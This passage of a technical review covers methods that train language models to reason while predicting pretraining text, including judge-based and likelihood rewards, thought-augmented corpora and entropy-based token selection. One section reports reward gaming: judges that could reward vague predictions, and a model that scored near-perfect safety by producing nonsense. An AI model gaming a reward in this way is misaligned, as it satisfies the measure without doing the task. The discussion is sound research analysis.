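RPT and RLP both score a thought on a single token of the document. That token often depends more on wording than on reasoning. In the proof about odd numbers, the sentence after "n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1)" begins with "Hence". "So" or "Thus" would work equally well, and finding the missing factor of 2 doesn't help the model choose between them. The reasoning only helps predict the "8" later in the sentence. If the target is the whole sentence, the reward can depend on what the author claims.

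A longer target rules out exact matching, though. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) measured how well small models predict written proofs in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. Even after training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged a log-likelihood of about −1.11 per token, or a probability of roughly one third. At that rate, it would reproduce a 20-token sentence exactly about once in four billion attempts. Nearly every group of rollouts would contain no match, so the model would have nothing to learn from.

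They also tried using the probability of the whole true answer as the reward, which is what an exact-match reward would average to over many samples. The Llama model learned almost nothing from this on proofs, and its average log-likelihood stayed at −1.29 per token. A reward for whole sentences therefore has to either compare meanings, which requires a second model as a judge, or use log-likelihoods, which stay informative when probabilities are tiny.

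### Judging a sentence by its meaning

*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, Tencent, September 2025) introduces RLPT, a method that uses a judge. RLPT starts with a supervised stage, called the *cold start*, because a freshly pretrained model doesn't reliably follow instructions. This stage fine-tunes the model on instruction-following examples until it can respond to a prompt that asks it to reason and then mark off its prediction.

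Next, a standard language toolkit splits web pages, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and online discussions into sentences, and a filter drops the very short ones. The team also tried having a language model cut the text into reasoning steps, but this brought no clear improvement. The model then practises two tasks:

- It reads the start of a document, thinks, and writes the next sentence.
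- It reads a passage with one sentence missing, including the sentence after the gap, thinks, and fills the gap.

The model writes eight responses to each prompt. The judge compares each predicted sentence with several of the true sentences that follow and scores it 1 if it means the same as the beginning of that passage, or 0 if it doesn't. This applies RPT's prefix-matching rule to meaning instead of bytes. GRPO then uses the scores to update the model.

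An earlier version compared the prediction with the next sentence only, and the gains were small. A sentence can contain anything from a single formula to the full solution to a subproblem, and a model that correctly predicted two sentences at once scored 0. Li and colleagues call these errors false positives, but a correct prediction scored as wrong is a false negative. The prefix rule made training more stable, and the model wrote longer responses and did better at maths.

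The printed example shows the kind of sentence that reasoning can predict. The text is computing a Fourier transform and has split an integral into a cosine part, which equals 2 sin(aξ)/ξ, and a sine part, which is 0. The model reasons that the author will combine them next, considers whether the author might treat ξ = 0 separately, and predicts a sentence stating the final formula.

The table shows accuracy in percent for the 4-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3. KOR-Bench tests reasoning that depends little on prior knowledge, and AIME is a difficult American maths competition.

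| Test | As released | After the cold start | After RLPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 30.6 | 77.8 | 80.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 16.0 | 59.7 | 64.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 17.7 | 31.3 | 39.4 |
| KOR-Bench | 3.7 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.3 | 20.6 | 27.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.5 | 21.9 | 27.2 |

Most of the improvement over the released model comes from the cold start, so RLPT's own contribution is the difference between the last two columns. RLPT added 0.6 to 3.4 points per test on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The largest gain was 11.6 points, for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GPQA-Diamond. Like the early Nemotron checkpoint on MMLU, this model started below random guessing, at 16.7%, so part of its gain probably came from just learning to give a usable answer.

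The experiments don't include a model that continued ordinary pretraining on the same documents, so they show that RLPT is better than stopping after the cold start, but not that it is better than next-token training. The corpus also included curated maths questions with answers, so the maths gains don't come from ordinary text alone.

The team measured how often the model solved a problem at least once in eight tries, which helps distinguish new ability from greater reliability. On AMC23, the single-try success rate rose from 65.9% to 77.1%, but the eight-try rate rose only from 91.8% to 92.1%. On AIME 2024, the single-try rate rose by 6.6 points and the eight-try rate by 5.0. RLPT seems to have made the model more reliable on the easier competition and able to solve a few new problems on the harder one, though an AIME set has only 30 problems. Reinforcement learning on maths questions then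 reduced RLPT's single-try lead to 2.3 points on AIME 2024 and 1.3 on AIME 2025, just as RLP's lead had shrunk.

### Thinking between pretraining and later training

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (January 2026), Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta use a judge after preparing the model differently. They propose a *mid-training* stage between pretraining and the usual training on questions. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, annotates ordinary web and maths text with thoughts.

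The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model trains on half of the corpus with ordinary next-token prediction, on both the original text and the inserted thoughts. For the other half, gpt-oss-120b only marks where a thought should go. The Llama model reads up to that point, writes its own thought and continues the text. Then gpt-oss-120b compares the continuation with the original and gives 1 for a sufficient match and 0 otherwise, which is the only reward at this stage.

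The table shows average accuracy on four maths tests and GPQA-Diamond. The last column adds reinforcement learning on maths questions with checkable answers.

| Mid-training | Before maths training | After maths training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| Raw text | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| Text with thoughts | 22.2% | 34.8% |
| Text with thoughts, then the judged stage | 33.9% | 38.4% |

The team's headline result is a 3.2-fold improvement, from 12.0% to 38.4%. Most of the gain comes from the thoughts that gpt-oss-120b wrote. The judged stage added 11.7 points before the maths training and 3.6 after it. The improvement also looks larger because the base model was weak to begin with, scoring only 1.2% on GSM8K.

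Tan and colleagues repeated the mid-training on a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, which gained much less. The averages they print don't match the individual test scores, so the averages here are recalculated from those scores. The released model averages 59.0%. Training on text with thoughts lowers that to 42.9%, and a short judged stage raises it to 59.5%, mostly repairing the damage from the previous stage.

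In a separate experiment, the same team rewarded a model for more than resembling the original document. A 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 wrote 128-token continuations without generating any thoughts. A judge scored them for quality, sometimes together with safety or factual accuracy, and could prefer the model's text to the original. In the run that targeted safety, safety scores rose from 76.9 to 91.1 but factual accuracy fell from 42.3 to 38.0, so training improved only what the judge was instructed to score.

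### When a judge and a likelihood reward disagree

A likelihood reward for a sentence is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its true tokens after a thought, as in Quiet-STaR, which uses shorter stretches of text. The reward doesn't depend on the sentence the model itself predicts. *GeneralThinker* (2026) applies the same idea to questions with known answers by replacing the model's answer with the true one and running the result through the model again.

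Suppose the proof has reached "n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1)", and the true next sentence is "Hence n² − 1 is divisible by 8." In rollout A, the rationale includes the fact that k or k + 1 is even, and the model predicts "So 8 divides n² − 1." In rollout B, the rationale includes only the factor of 4, and the model predicts "Hence n² − 1 is divisible by 4." The table gives invented probabilities for each part of the true sentence, treating each part as one token.

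| Part of the true sentence | After thought A | After thought B |
|---|---|---|
| Hence | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| n² − 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| is divisible by | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| **Log-likelihood of the sentence** | −4.31 | −3.21 |
| **Judge's score for the prediction** | 1 | 0 |

The judge accepts A because it rephrases the author's claim, and rejects B because its claim is weaker. The likelihood reward favours B because thought A leads the model to expect "So 8 divides", which makes the author's wording less likely. The three small losses on that wording outweigh the large gain on "8". After the group average is subtracted, training on the judge's scores makes thought A more likely, while training on the likelihood reward makes it less likely.

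*RLPR* (2025) also objects that likelihood rewards are too sensitive to synonyms. In its example, one set of token probabilities is 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and another differs only in having 0.05 for the first token. The second product is five times the first. Averaging the probabilities instead of multiplying them gives 0.54 and 0.55, but it would also hide the effect of a single decisive token like the 8.

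Some of this noise should cancel out over a large corpus, because other authors do write "So 8 divides". The likelihood reward also trains the model to estimate how likely a claim is, whereas the judge's reward of 1 or 0, as with RPT, only trains it to find the most likely claim. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on MATH, a set of competition problems. They measured accuracy and *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. The Llama model reached nearly the same accuracy with right-or-wrong rewards (42.7%) as with likelihood rewards (43.3%), but its perplexity on the true answers was 13.9 with right-or-wrong rewards and 2.2 with likelihood rewards.

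### What a model can learn from a judge's mistakes

A judge that checked for plausibility instead of comparing meanings would also wrongly accept Rollout B. Its claim that n² − 1 is divisible by 4 is true and follows from the text, and the sentence reads as finished.

Such errors are more serious in reinforcement learning than in a one-off evaluation, because the model learns to repeat whatever earns a reward. If a specific prediction matches the true sentence 20% of the time, but the judge wrongly accepts a vague one, such as "This gives the desired result", 30% of the time, training will favour vague sentences. RLPT's prefix rule may strengthen this effect, because the judge's printed instructions set no minimum length for a prediction, and a short, general opening is easier to get right than a detailed claim. Neither team reports how often its judge makes mistakes when matching a prediction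 to the document, or whether the models learned to exploit them.

Related experiments by Tan and colleagues show that judges have such biases. Before they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to judge quality, it tended to prefer continuations that felt complete over ones that fitted the context. They also gave three models identical instructions to look for false claims in 200 passages of original web text. GPT-4o found definite errors in 2% of the passages and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model found none, but gpt-oss-120b, which was also the judge in the mid-training experiments, found them in 21%. Under the strictest instructions they tested, GPT-4o's figure rose to 39.5%. Checking facts is harder than comparing two sentences, so these figures don't give an error rate for the matching task.

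A narrow criterion is especially easy to satisfy. When the team trained the Llama 2 model on its own continuations without a judge to filter them, the model ended up producing meaningless strings of words and symbols. It scored 99.5 for safety, higher than any of the useful models, because nonsense is rarely unsafe. The reward the team actually used combined safety with quality, which guards against this.

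Using the same model to supply rewards and judge the results can also make a gain look larger than it is. In the quality experiment, the trained model's continuations beat the original model's 86.3% of the time according to gpt-oss-120b, which had also supplied the rewards. On standard multiple-choice tests, the average score rose only from 47.6% to 50.8%. The maths results from RLPT and mid-training don't have this problem, since those tests have checkable answers.

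### When the thoughts disappear

A likelihood reward needs no judge, but on long texts it can train the model to almost stop thinking. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models on about 50,000 proofs and, separately, on about 50,000 general instructions with long answers. Under the log-likelihood reward, the Llama model's thoughts on proofs shrank from 474 tokens to 9, of which about 5 were formatting. Its perplexity was 3.04, the same as that of a model trained on the proofs without thoughts. On maths problems with short answers, the thoughts got shorter at first and then recovered to several hundred tokens.

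The researchers found that at the start of training, the true answer tended to be less likely after longer thoughts, which would push the model towards short ones. They also suggest that a long answer gives the model time to do the necessary computation in its hidden states while it writes. The training rule probably contributes too, because, like Quiet-STaR's, it includes a next-token loss on the true text, so the model can improve its predictions without using its thoughts.

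Penalising short thoughts kept them long but made the predictions worse. Training the model beforehand to predict answers after a thought also kept the length stable, but the model only matched one trained without thoughts. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that JEPO, an earlier likelihood method, beat ordinary supervised training on long answers, but only after about ten times as much training.

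In the judged stage of mid-training, by contrast, the thoughts grew longer as the rewards rose. The judge may have helped, because the model had to write the continuation itself and its reward didn't depend on next-token loss. But the model had also already learned from thoughts written by gpt-oss-120b, which gave it a better starting point than the 3-billion-parameter models had.

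## Can thoughts be written into the training text in advance?

In Tan and colleagues' mid-training experiments, most of the gain came from thoughts that a stronger model had already written into the text. Other researchers have built whole methods around adding thoughts in advance. A language model, the *generator*, reads a document and writes the reasoning that leads to its next part. The researchers add these thoughts to the document and train a second model on the augmented text with ordinary next-token prediction. This needs no rollouts, rewards or policy gradient, and the generator can write all the thoughts before training starts.

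In their experiments, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, used GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, as the generator. They split each document into chunks of about eight sentences. For each chunk, they asked GPT-4o-mini to supply the missing background knowledge and the reasoning behind every claim. One of the documents is a tutorial on principal component analysis, which summarises data by finding the directions in which it varies most. Shortened and reworded, part of the augmented tutorial looks like this:

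> *Thought:* Compute the covariance matrix of the centred data. Its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue points in the direction of greatest variance. Finding that direction means making the sum of squared distances from the origin as large as possible.
>
> *Document:* The second step is to find the best new axis. The farther the projected points are from the origin, the better, so we need the largest sum of squares.

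### The generator has read ahead

The sum of squared distances appears in the thought before it appears in the tutorial. GPT-4o-mini could include it because its prompt contained the text on both sides of the gap. In Quiet-STaR, RPT and RLP, the model is given only the earlier text when it generates a thought. A generator that is also given the later text can put the answer in the thought. In the proof about odd numbers, the thought could include "this makes 8", and almost any model would then predict the 8. A low loss on the document's own words is therefore not evidence that the trained model has learned to reason.

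The trained model also has to predict the thought, however. For a thought Z and the chunk X that follows it, training maximises

log p(Z | earlier text) + log p(X | earlier text, Z)

A thought that gives away the ending makes the second term easy but the first hard, because the model has to predict that thought without having seen the ending. The first term trains the model to produce, from the earlier text alone, the kind of reasoning that someone who had read ahead would write.

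Nearly all the thoughts the model trains on point to the right ending, so it may learn to rely on thoughts more than it should. After training, it has to write its own, and some of them will point to the wrong ending.

### Thoughts compared with raw and rephrased text

Ruan and colleagues wanted to know how much a model could learn from a limited amount of text. They took TinyLlama, an openly released model with 1.1 billion parameters and no special training in maths, and continued pretraining it on 480 million tokens from FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 1.1 billion tokens of thoughts for this text, or 2.3 for every original token.

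Each model trained on 8 billion tokens, counting repeats. The model with thoughts went through its text about five times, while one without them could go through the original pages about 16 times. Another model trained on 8 billion tokens of FineMath without repeats, and the researchers had expected its performance to be an upper bound. Two more trained on versions of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had rephrased, and one of those versions had detailed reasoning worked into the text.

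The table shows accuracy in percent. MMLU-STEM is the science and maths part of MMLU.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 million tokens, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 | 27.3 |
| 8 billion different tokens | 11.2 | 13.3 | 30.6 |
| Rephrased in four styles | 11.1 | 12.4 | 31.4 |
| Rephrased with reasoning added | 19.4 | 21.1 | 34.5 |
| Original text with thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 | 35.9 |

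The model with thoughts beat even the model trained on almost 17 times as much original text. Its closest competitor was trained on text rephrased with reasoning, which came from the same generator and contained slightly more synthetic text (1.3 billion tokens).

The tests may have slightly favoured the model with thoughts, because the prompts included worked examples that GPT-4o-mini had written with the same instructions it used for the thoughts. But every method did better with these examples than with the standard ones from earlier research, and the rephrasing models fell further behind with the standard ones.

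### Why the thoughts have their own marked space

Ruan and colleagues put special tokens around every thought so the model can tell the author's words from the added reasoning. Without these tokens, it would learn that web pages are full of explanations their authors never wrote. During tests, the researchers put the reasoning in their worked examples between the same tokens, and the model then wrote its own reasoning between them before answering.

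To test this design, they gave the trained model its worked examples as ordinary text and stopped it from producing the special tokens. Accuracy fell from 25.4% to 20.3% on MATH and from 33.6% to 23.0% on GSM8K. In a second test, they trained a model on the same thoughts without marks, mixed with randomly chosen chunks of the original text. This model scored 22.4% on MATH and 20.2% on GSM8K.

### Thoughts after the whole document

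Wang, Yang and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) used a simpler method in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*. The generator reads a whole document and follows a prompt to simulate an expert thinking it through in depth. The researchers append the result to the document and train a model on both.

One of their documents is a single sentence stating that 890 is the largest positive integer n for which n³ + 100 is divisible by n + 10. In the generated thought, dividing n³ + 100 by n + 10 leaves a remainder of −900, so n + 10 has to divide 900, and the largest possible n is 890. Wang and colleagues argue that a model can hardly learn to predict the token "890" from the sentence alone, except by memorising it.

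In this arrangement, though, the model still has to predict the first "890" without help, because the thought comes afterwards. The benefit has to come from learning to predict the derivation, which the model might then reproduce on similar problems.

The procedure doesn't check whether the thoughts are true. In another example, the generator produces the false statement that pigeons are flightless for a news item about the rediscovery of a rare pheasant pigeon, and the model is trained on that statement too.

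The largest experiment trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on educational and mathematical web text, each on 100 billion tokens. Qwen3-8B generated the thoughts. Because the thoughts counted towards the token total, the model with thoughts was trained on only about a third as many documents as the other. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the last column also includes a reading comprehension test and MMLU-Pro.

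| Model | Training tokens | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 100 billion | 19.2 | 9.1 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| With thoughts | 100 billion | 50.1 | 21.8 | 46.7 | 43.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 47.0 | 14.1 | 57.6 | 46.8 |

Wang and colleagues point out that their model's average score comes close to that of Llama 3.1 8B with 1/150 as much training data. The model is ahead only in maths, which made up a large part of its training text, and it is 11 points behind on MMLU. Their count of 100 billion training tokens also leaves out the data used to train Qwen3-8B, which generated the thoughts.

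The same team trained each of three existing models on 100 billion tokens of text with added thoughts, then on 350,000 worked examples from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The comparison models skipped the first step.

| Model | Average of ten tests without thoughts | Average with thoughts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 38.7 | 45.2 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 31.3 | 43.0 | 11.7 |
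| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 59.5 | 62.6 | 3.1 |

The 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved most, so the gain doesn't simply shrink as models get larger. Its score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 5.8% to 18.6%. Wang and colleagues think Llama had more to gain because its original training text contained less reasoning. The largest Qwen model improved on most tests but fell from 28% to 25% on a set of problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

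### Thoughts for chosen words

In *TOW* (short for "thoughts of words"), Xu, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o only the text before a chosen word and asked for a short thought and a guess at the word. They withheld the word because a generator that can see the answer may just paraphrase it.

They took 6,000 documents, half from OpenWebMath and half from C4, picked 15 words at random from each document, and sorted the words into four classes. The examples in the table come from a passage in which Bruce Lee meets a film director at noon for a two-hour lunch and misses an event because no flights leave after 2 pm.

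| Class | How a word gets there | What goes into the text | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | It is on a standard list of very common words | Nothing | "the" |
| Exact match | GPT-4o guesses it | A short thought | The "2" in "2 pm", because noon plus two hours is 2 pm |
| Soft consistent | The guess is wrong, but the thought fits the true word | A short thought | The "2" in "2 hours", because lunches last up to two or three hours |
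| Unpredictable | Neither the guess nor the thought fits | The label "unpredictable" | "Kung-fu", describing the director |

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each thought fitted the true word. In about a quarter of the 200 decisions they checked by hand, it had accepted a thought they would have rejected. GPT-4o-mini also shortened the thoughts to 15 words or fewer. For soft consistent words, its input for this step included the true word, so the answer could leak back into the thoughts.

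The result was about 73,000 thoughts in 8 million tokens of text. Xu and colleagues trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on this text for 100 steps and compared them with the same models trained on the documents alone. The average score on four reasoning tests rose by 2.7 to 9.0 points. Llama 3 8B gained the most, and its GSM8K score rose from 17.3% to 40.0%. Qwen2.5 7B's GSM8K score fell from 13.9% to 11.7%. All five models also improved on two tests of whether a model avoids stating falsehoods.

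Short thoughts worked better than long ones. When the researchers kept GPT-4o's original thoughts, which averaged 67 tokens, Llama 3 8B scored 54.4% on CommonsenseQA. It scored 64.1% with short thoughts, which averaged 14 tokens, and 57.3% with none. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model loses track of the text when a thought is long.

### Better predictions on untouched text

The evidence so far comes from questions and answers. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford (2026) instead measured how well a model predicts ordinary web pages that contain no thoughts. They trained 300-million-parameter models from scratch on 200 million tokens of web text, repeating the text for as long as that helped. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated the synthetic text.

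The researchers divided each document into equal pieces and had the generator write a thought at every split, using essentially the same instructions as Ruan and colleagues. The thoughts averaged 424 tokens. With 32 of them, an average web page of 1,243 tokens grows to nearly 15,000, more than three times what the model can read at once. They call the result a *megadoc*. They made another kind by joining many rephrasings of one page end to end. Each model also trained on the untouched originals, in a proportion they tuned.

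Without synthetic text, the best model had a loss of 3.55 per token on new web pages. Training it on 32 separate rephrasings of every page lowered the loss to 3.41, and inserting 32 thoughts lowered it by about another 0.07. Kim and colleagues estimated how much more real text the plain model would have needed to reach the same loss.

| Synthetic text, 32 per page | Equivalent amount of real text | Accuracy gain on three simple question sets |
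|---|---|---|
| Separate rephrasings | 1.48 times as much | 5% |
| Rephrasings joined together | 1.64 times as much | 6% |
| Thoughts inserted | 1.80 times as much | 9% |

Much of this benefit may have little to do with reasoning. A model trained too many times on a small corpus starts to memorise it. With either kind of megadoc, the models could train for five times as many steps before this happened. When Kim and colleagues used the training settings that suited separate rephrasings, the megadocs were still better, but their lead no longer grew with more synthetic text.

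They also note that Ruan and colleagues found no improvement in loss from adding thoughts to mathematical web text. Differences in the training set-ups could explain the disagreement. In the TinyLlama experiment, every chunk had a thought beside it, so a page without thoughts was unfamiliar to the trained model. Ruan and colleagues say that the loss on such pages is a poor measure for their models. The megadoc models, however, regularly trained on untouched pages. In a small test with joined rephrasings, mixing in real pages accounted for 70% of the improvement in loss. The megadoc generator also saw the whole document, while GPT-4o-mini saw only the chunk and the three before it. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether this made a difference.

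### Is it just distillation?

*Distillation* means training one model on another's output so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. In most of these experiments, the generator was more capable than the model it helped to train. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as the megadoc models had in real text. The thoughts might therefore help because they contain the generator's knowledge and habits, rather than because they make the documents easier to learn from. Each team ran at least one experiment that helps test this.

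Xu and colleagues describe their method as distillation, and they test other explanations for the gain. They trained models on the same documents without thoughts to control for the effect of the extra text. They also checked whether the models had merely learned how to format an answer. Mistral 7B used the right format in 79% of sampled answers after training with thoughts and in 91% after training without them, so formatting doesn't explain the gain. But on GSM8K, Llama 3 8B's answers averaged 230 tokens after training with thoughts and 84 without. It may have learned from GPT-4o to work problems out at greater length.

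Ruan and colleagues argue that their gains come mainly from pairing each thought with its chunk, and not merely from the quality of GPT-4o-mini's text. Their figures only partly support this. A model trained on the same thoughts, unmarked and placed next to unrelated chunks, still scored 22.4% on MATH, compared with 5.7% for the model trained repeatedly on the original text. It kept about 85% of the gain on MATH and about half on GSM8K. Pairing and marking the thoughts does help, but on MATH most of the improvement came from training on the text GPT-4o-mini had written.

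The controls in Wang and colleagues' work give mixed evidence on whether distillation explains the gains. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 40 billion tokens of ordinary text left its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, unchanged at 59.8%. With thoughts in the text, it scored 72.0%. When a 1.5-billion-parameter generator wrote the thoughts instead of the usual 7-billion-parameter one, the score rose further, to 75.5%. If distillation explained everything, a weaker teacher should make a worse student. However, the small generator scores 83.1% on MATH-500 itself, so it was still much better at maths than the model it was teaching. The gain on MMLU-Pro is harder to explain by distillation, because the small generator scores only 35.5% there, yet its thoughts helped raise the Llama model from 45.8% to 54.1%.

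Wang and colleagues also observe that a trained model can outperform its generator. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beats the generator of the same size on nine of ten tests. But the version trained without thoughts already beat the generator on five of them, probably because of the worked examples from DeepSeek-R1. The two models also learned from different sets of worked examples, so the researchers caution against comparing them directly.

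In the megadoc experiments, Kim and colleagues made the student larger. If thoughts only help a model that is much weaker than their generator, a stronger student should gain less. Instead, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gained more than the one with 300 million, by at least 0.06 in loss. This is useful evidence against that explanation, but the larger student was trained on only 200 million tokens of real text, so it may have been better at learning from the generator's output.

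They also cite an earlier experiment in which a single model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, rephrased a small set of articles many times and was then trained on the results. Its accuracy on questions about the articles improved by 16.6%, compared with at most 3.5% from training repeatedly on the originals. The gain can't have come from a stronger model's knowledge, but the text consisted of rephrasings, not thoughts.

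### A model that writes its own thoughts

The most direct way to answer the objection is to stop using the stronger generator. Ruan and colleagues had prepared for this by placing half of the thoughts, chosen at random, after their chunks. A model trained on that half learns to write a thought for a chunk it has already seen, so it can act as a generator itself. They call the resulting loop BoLT, for "bootstrapping latent thoughts":

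1. TinyLlama trains on 240 million tokens of text with thoughts by GPT-4o-mini.
2. The trained model reads a new corpus of 1.92 billion tokens, writes four thoughts for each chunk, and keeps one of them.
3. A fresh copy of the original TinyLlama trains on the new corpus with these thoughts, and becomes the generator for the next round.

The way the model chooses among its four thoughts matters, since training on its own unselected output might teach it nothing. Each thought Z for a chunk X gets the weight

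w = p(Z) · p(X | Z) / q(Z | X)

Here p(Z) is the probability of writing the thought before seeing the chunk, q(Z | X) is the probability of writing it after seeing the chunk, and p(X | Z) is the probability of the chunk given the thought. All three also depend on the earlier text. The model samples a thought with probability proportional to its weight.

In the proof about odd numbers, suppose the model has written just two thoughts for the ending "8". The probabilities are invented.

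| Thought | p(Z) | p(X given Z) | q(Z given X) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "One of k and k + 1 is even" | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| "The next number is 8" | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The second thought makes the 8 more likely, but it gets a much lower weight because a model mostly generates it after seeing the answer. The model keeps the first thought 77% of the time (0.64 out of 0.83). The weights therefore offer some protection against thoughts that merely reveal the ending. With more samples, the choice comes closer to what an ideal reader would infer. In the experiments, accuracy on MATH rose steadily as the number of samples per chunk increased from one to eight.

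MATH scores also improved each round through the third, then levelled off. When the researchers fine-tuned each model on maths questions before testing, scores were still rising in the fourth round. The models beat those trained on the plain corpus, both for the same number of passes and for the same total number of tokens. The results average several training runs, but they use each run's best score during training, which makes all the models look slightly better than they were.

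Because every round starts from the original TinyLlama, the later models never train on text written by GPT-4o-mini. The corpus doesn't change either, so the improvement between rounds has to come from better thoughts. This is the strongest evidence that distillation isn't the whole explanation. GPT-4o-mini still has an indirect influence, since the first generator learned to write thoughts from it.

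When the researchers tested the models with worked examples in the prompt, scores on GSM8K's word problems fell from one round of the loop to the next, though they stayed above those of the models trained on plain text. The models also tended to get worse at predicting general web pages as they trained on more mathematical text. Ruan and colleagues suspect that so much mathematics weakened the models' understanding of ordinary language. The decline on GSM8K disappeared when they fine-tuned the models on similar questions before testing them.

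A cleaner experiment would train the generator and the student from scratch on the same text. Kim and colleagues thought this would take too much compute, because a model needs far more than 200 million tokens of training before it can write useful synthetic text. In the rephrasing experiment they cite, even text from an instruction-trained Llama model with a billion parameters was of no real use, and it made some of the larger students worse.

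## Which tokens are worth thinking about?

The megadoc experiments inserted up to 32 thoughts into each web page, and Quiet-STaR inserts one after every token. Most of those thoughts probably do little. Zelikman and colleagues compared the log-likelihood of tokens with and without Quiet-STaR's thoughts and found almost no improvement on average. The thoughts barely changed the likelihood of most tokens but made a small fraction of hard ones much easier to predict.

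After "the person is run-", the token "ing" is so likely that more thought can hardly help. *Learning to Generate Internal Rationales from Ordinary Text* conjectures that the same is true of most tokens in online text. In one of its examples, a forum post by someone who has expanded sin 5θ and can't get it into the form a textbook gives, thoughts made some tokens easier to predict and others harder. The largest gains seemed to come where the model had to recall something relevant, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. This fits the locality argument of Prystawski and colleagues, in which a thought connects facts that seldom appear near each other.

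Part of the skew is arithmetic, because a token with a probability of 0.95 can gain at most 0.05 in log-likelihood, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain up to 4.6. Even a useless thought that made the model's predictions slightly less confident would raise the probability of the least likely tokens. The kinds of token that gained are therefore better evidence of reasoning than the skew, though the researchers identified them by inspecting examples and gave no counts.

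### Two kinds of hard token

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) separates two sources of uncertainty. Uncertainty is *epistemic* when the model lacks knowledge, as when it is unsure how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one correct continuation. It is *aleatoric* when the text could continue in many natural ways, as after "Vänern is". Even a perfect model would have this uncertainty, and no amount of training or thinking removes it.

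The usual measure of a model's uncertainty is *entropy*, −Σ p ln p over the possible next tokens. It is zero when the model is certain and grows as the model spreads probability more widely. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so it can't show which kind of uncertainty produced them. In this invented example, the model gives each of four candidates a probability of 0.25.

| | "n² − 1 is divisible by …" | "The letter was signed by Mrs …" |
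|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 2, 4, 8, 16 | Adams, Brown, Clark, Jones |
| Entropy before the thought | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Prediction after the thought | 0.85 for 8, 0.05 for each of the others | 0.85 for Brown, 0.05 for each of the others |
| Average change in log-likelihood | +1.22 | −0.90 |

In the proof, the text always continues with 8, and the model can infer this because either k or k + 1 is even. The four surnames are equally common in such letters, and nothing earlier in the text favours any of them. A thought that points to Brown is right a quarter of the time, and it hurts the prediction more when it is wrong than it helps when it is right. So no thought about the surname can improve the prediction on average.

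### Choosing positions by entropy

RPT selects its training positions by entropy. Dong and colleagues run a small proxy model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the text and compute the entropy over its 16 most likely next tokens at each position. They drop positions where the entropy is below a threshold and train on the rest. This takes little compute because the proxy processes each document once and generates no thoughts.

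The filter removes tokens like the "ing" in "running" but keeps the surname. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared low- and high-entropy tokens during reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The low-entropy tokens were mostly common words such as "the" and "of". The high-entropy tokens included more meaningful words, but also many of the same common ones.

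The filter can also discard a token that would benefit greatly from thought, because entropy is low when the model is confident, even if it is wrong. Suppose the correct next token after "n² − 1 is divisible by" is 8, but the model gives 4 a probability of 0.95, 8 a probability of 0.03 and everything else 0.02. The entropy is only about 0.23, well under 0.5, the lowest threshold Dong and colleagues used to sort their test positions. Yet a thought that raised the probability of 8 to 0.80 would gain 3.3 in log-likelihood, more than in any other example so far.

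These errors probably matter less in competition solutions than on Wikipedia, where RPT's recipe broke down when Xing and colleagues tried it. But mathematical text has arbitrary tokens too. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a solution about students leaving a row of seats. One sentence introduces the probability p that nobody has to pass anyone else, and the model has to guess the word after "is the". The word is "probability", and guessing it doesn't require working out anything about the students. An RPT model wrote 1,376 tokens considering words such as "number", "reciprocal" and "case", then guessed "same". Tian and colleagues' own model got the word right in 165 tokens, mostly from the grammar of the sentence.

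Their method keeps RPT's exact-match reward but changes the order of the positions. It sorts tokens into easy, medium and hard by entropy, favours the easier ones for the first 30% of training, then shifts gradually towards the harder ones until the 70% mark. It also shortens the thoughts by lowering the length requested in the prompt from 800 tokens at the start to 160 by the end. Tokens that reinforcement learning skips still get ordinary next-token training.

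Starting from the same kind of 14-billion-parameter model as RPT, this method predicted 46.9% of test tokens correctly, averaged over the three difficulty levels, compared with 35.9% for RPT. Without the easy-to-hard order of positions, accuracy fell to 43.2%. Without next-token training on the tokens that entropy selection skips, it fell to 33.8%, slightly below RPT.

### Choosing positions at random

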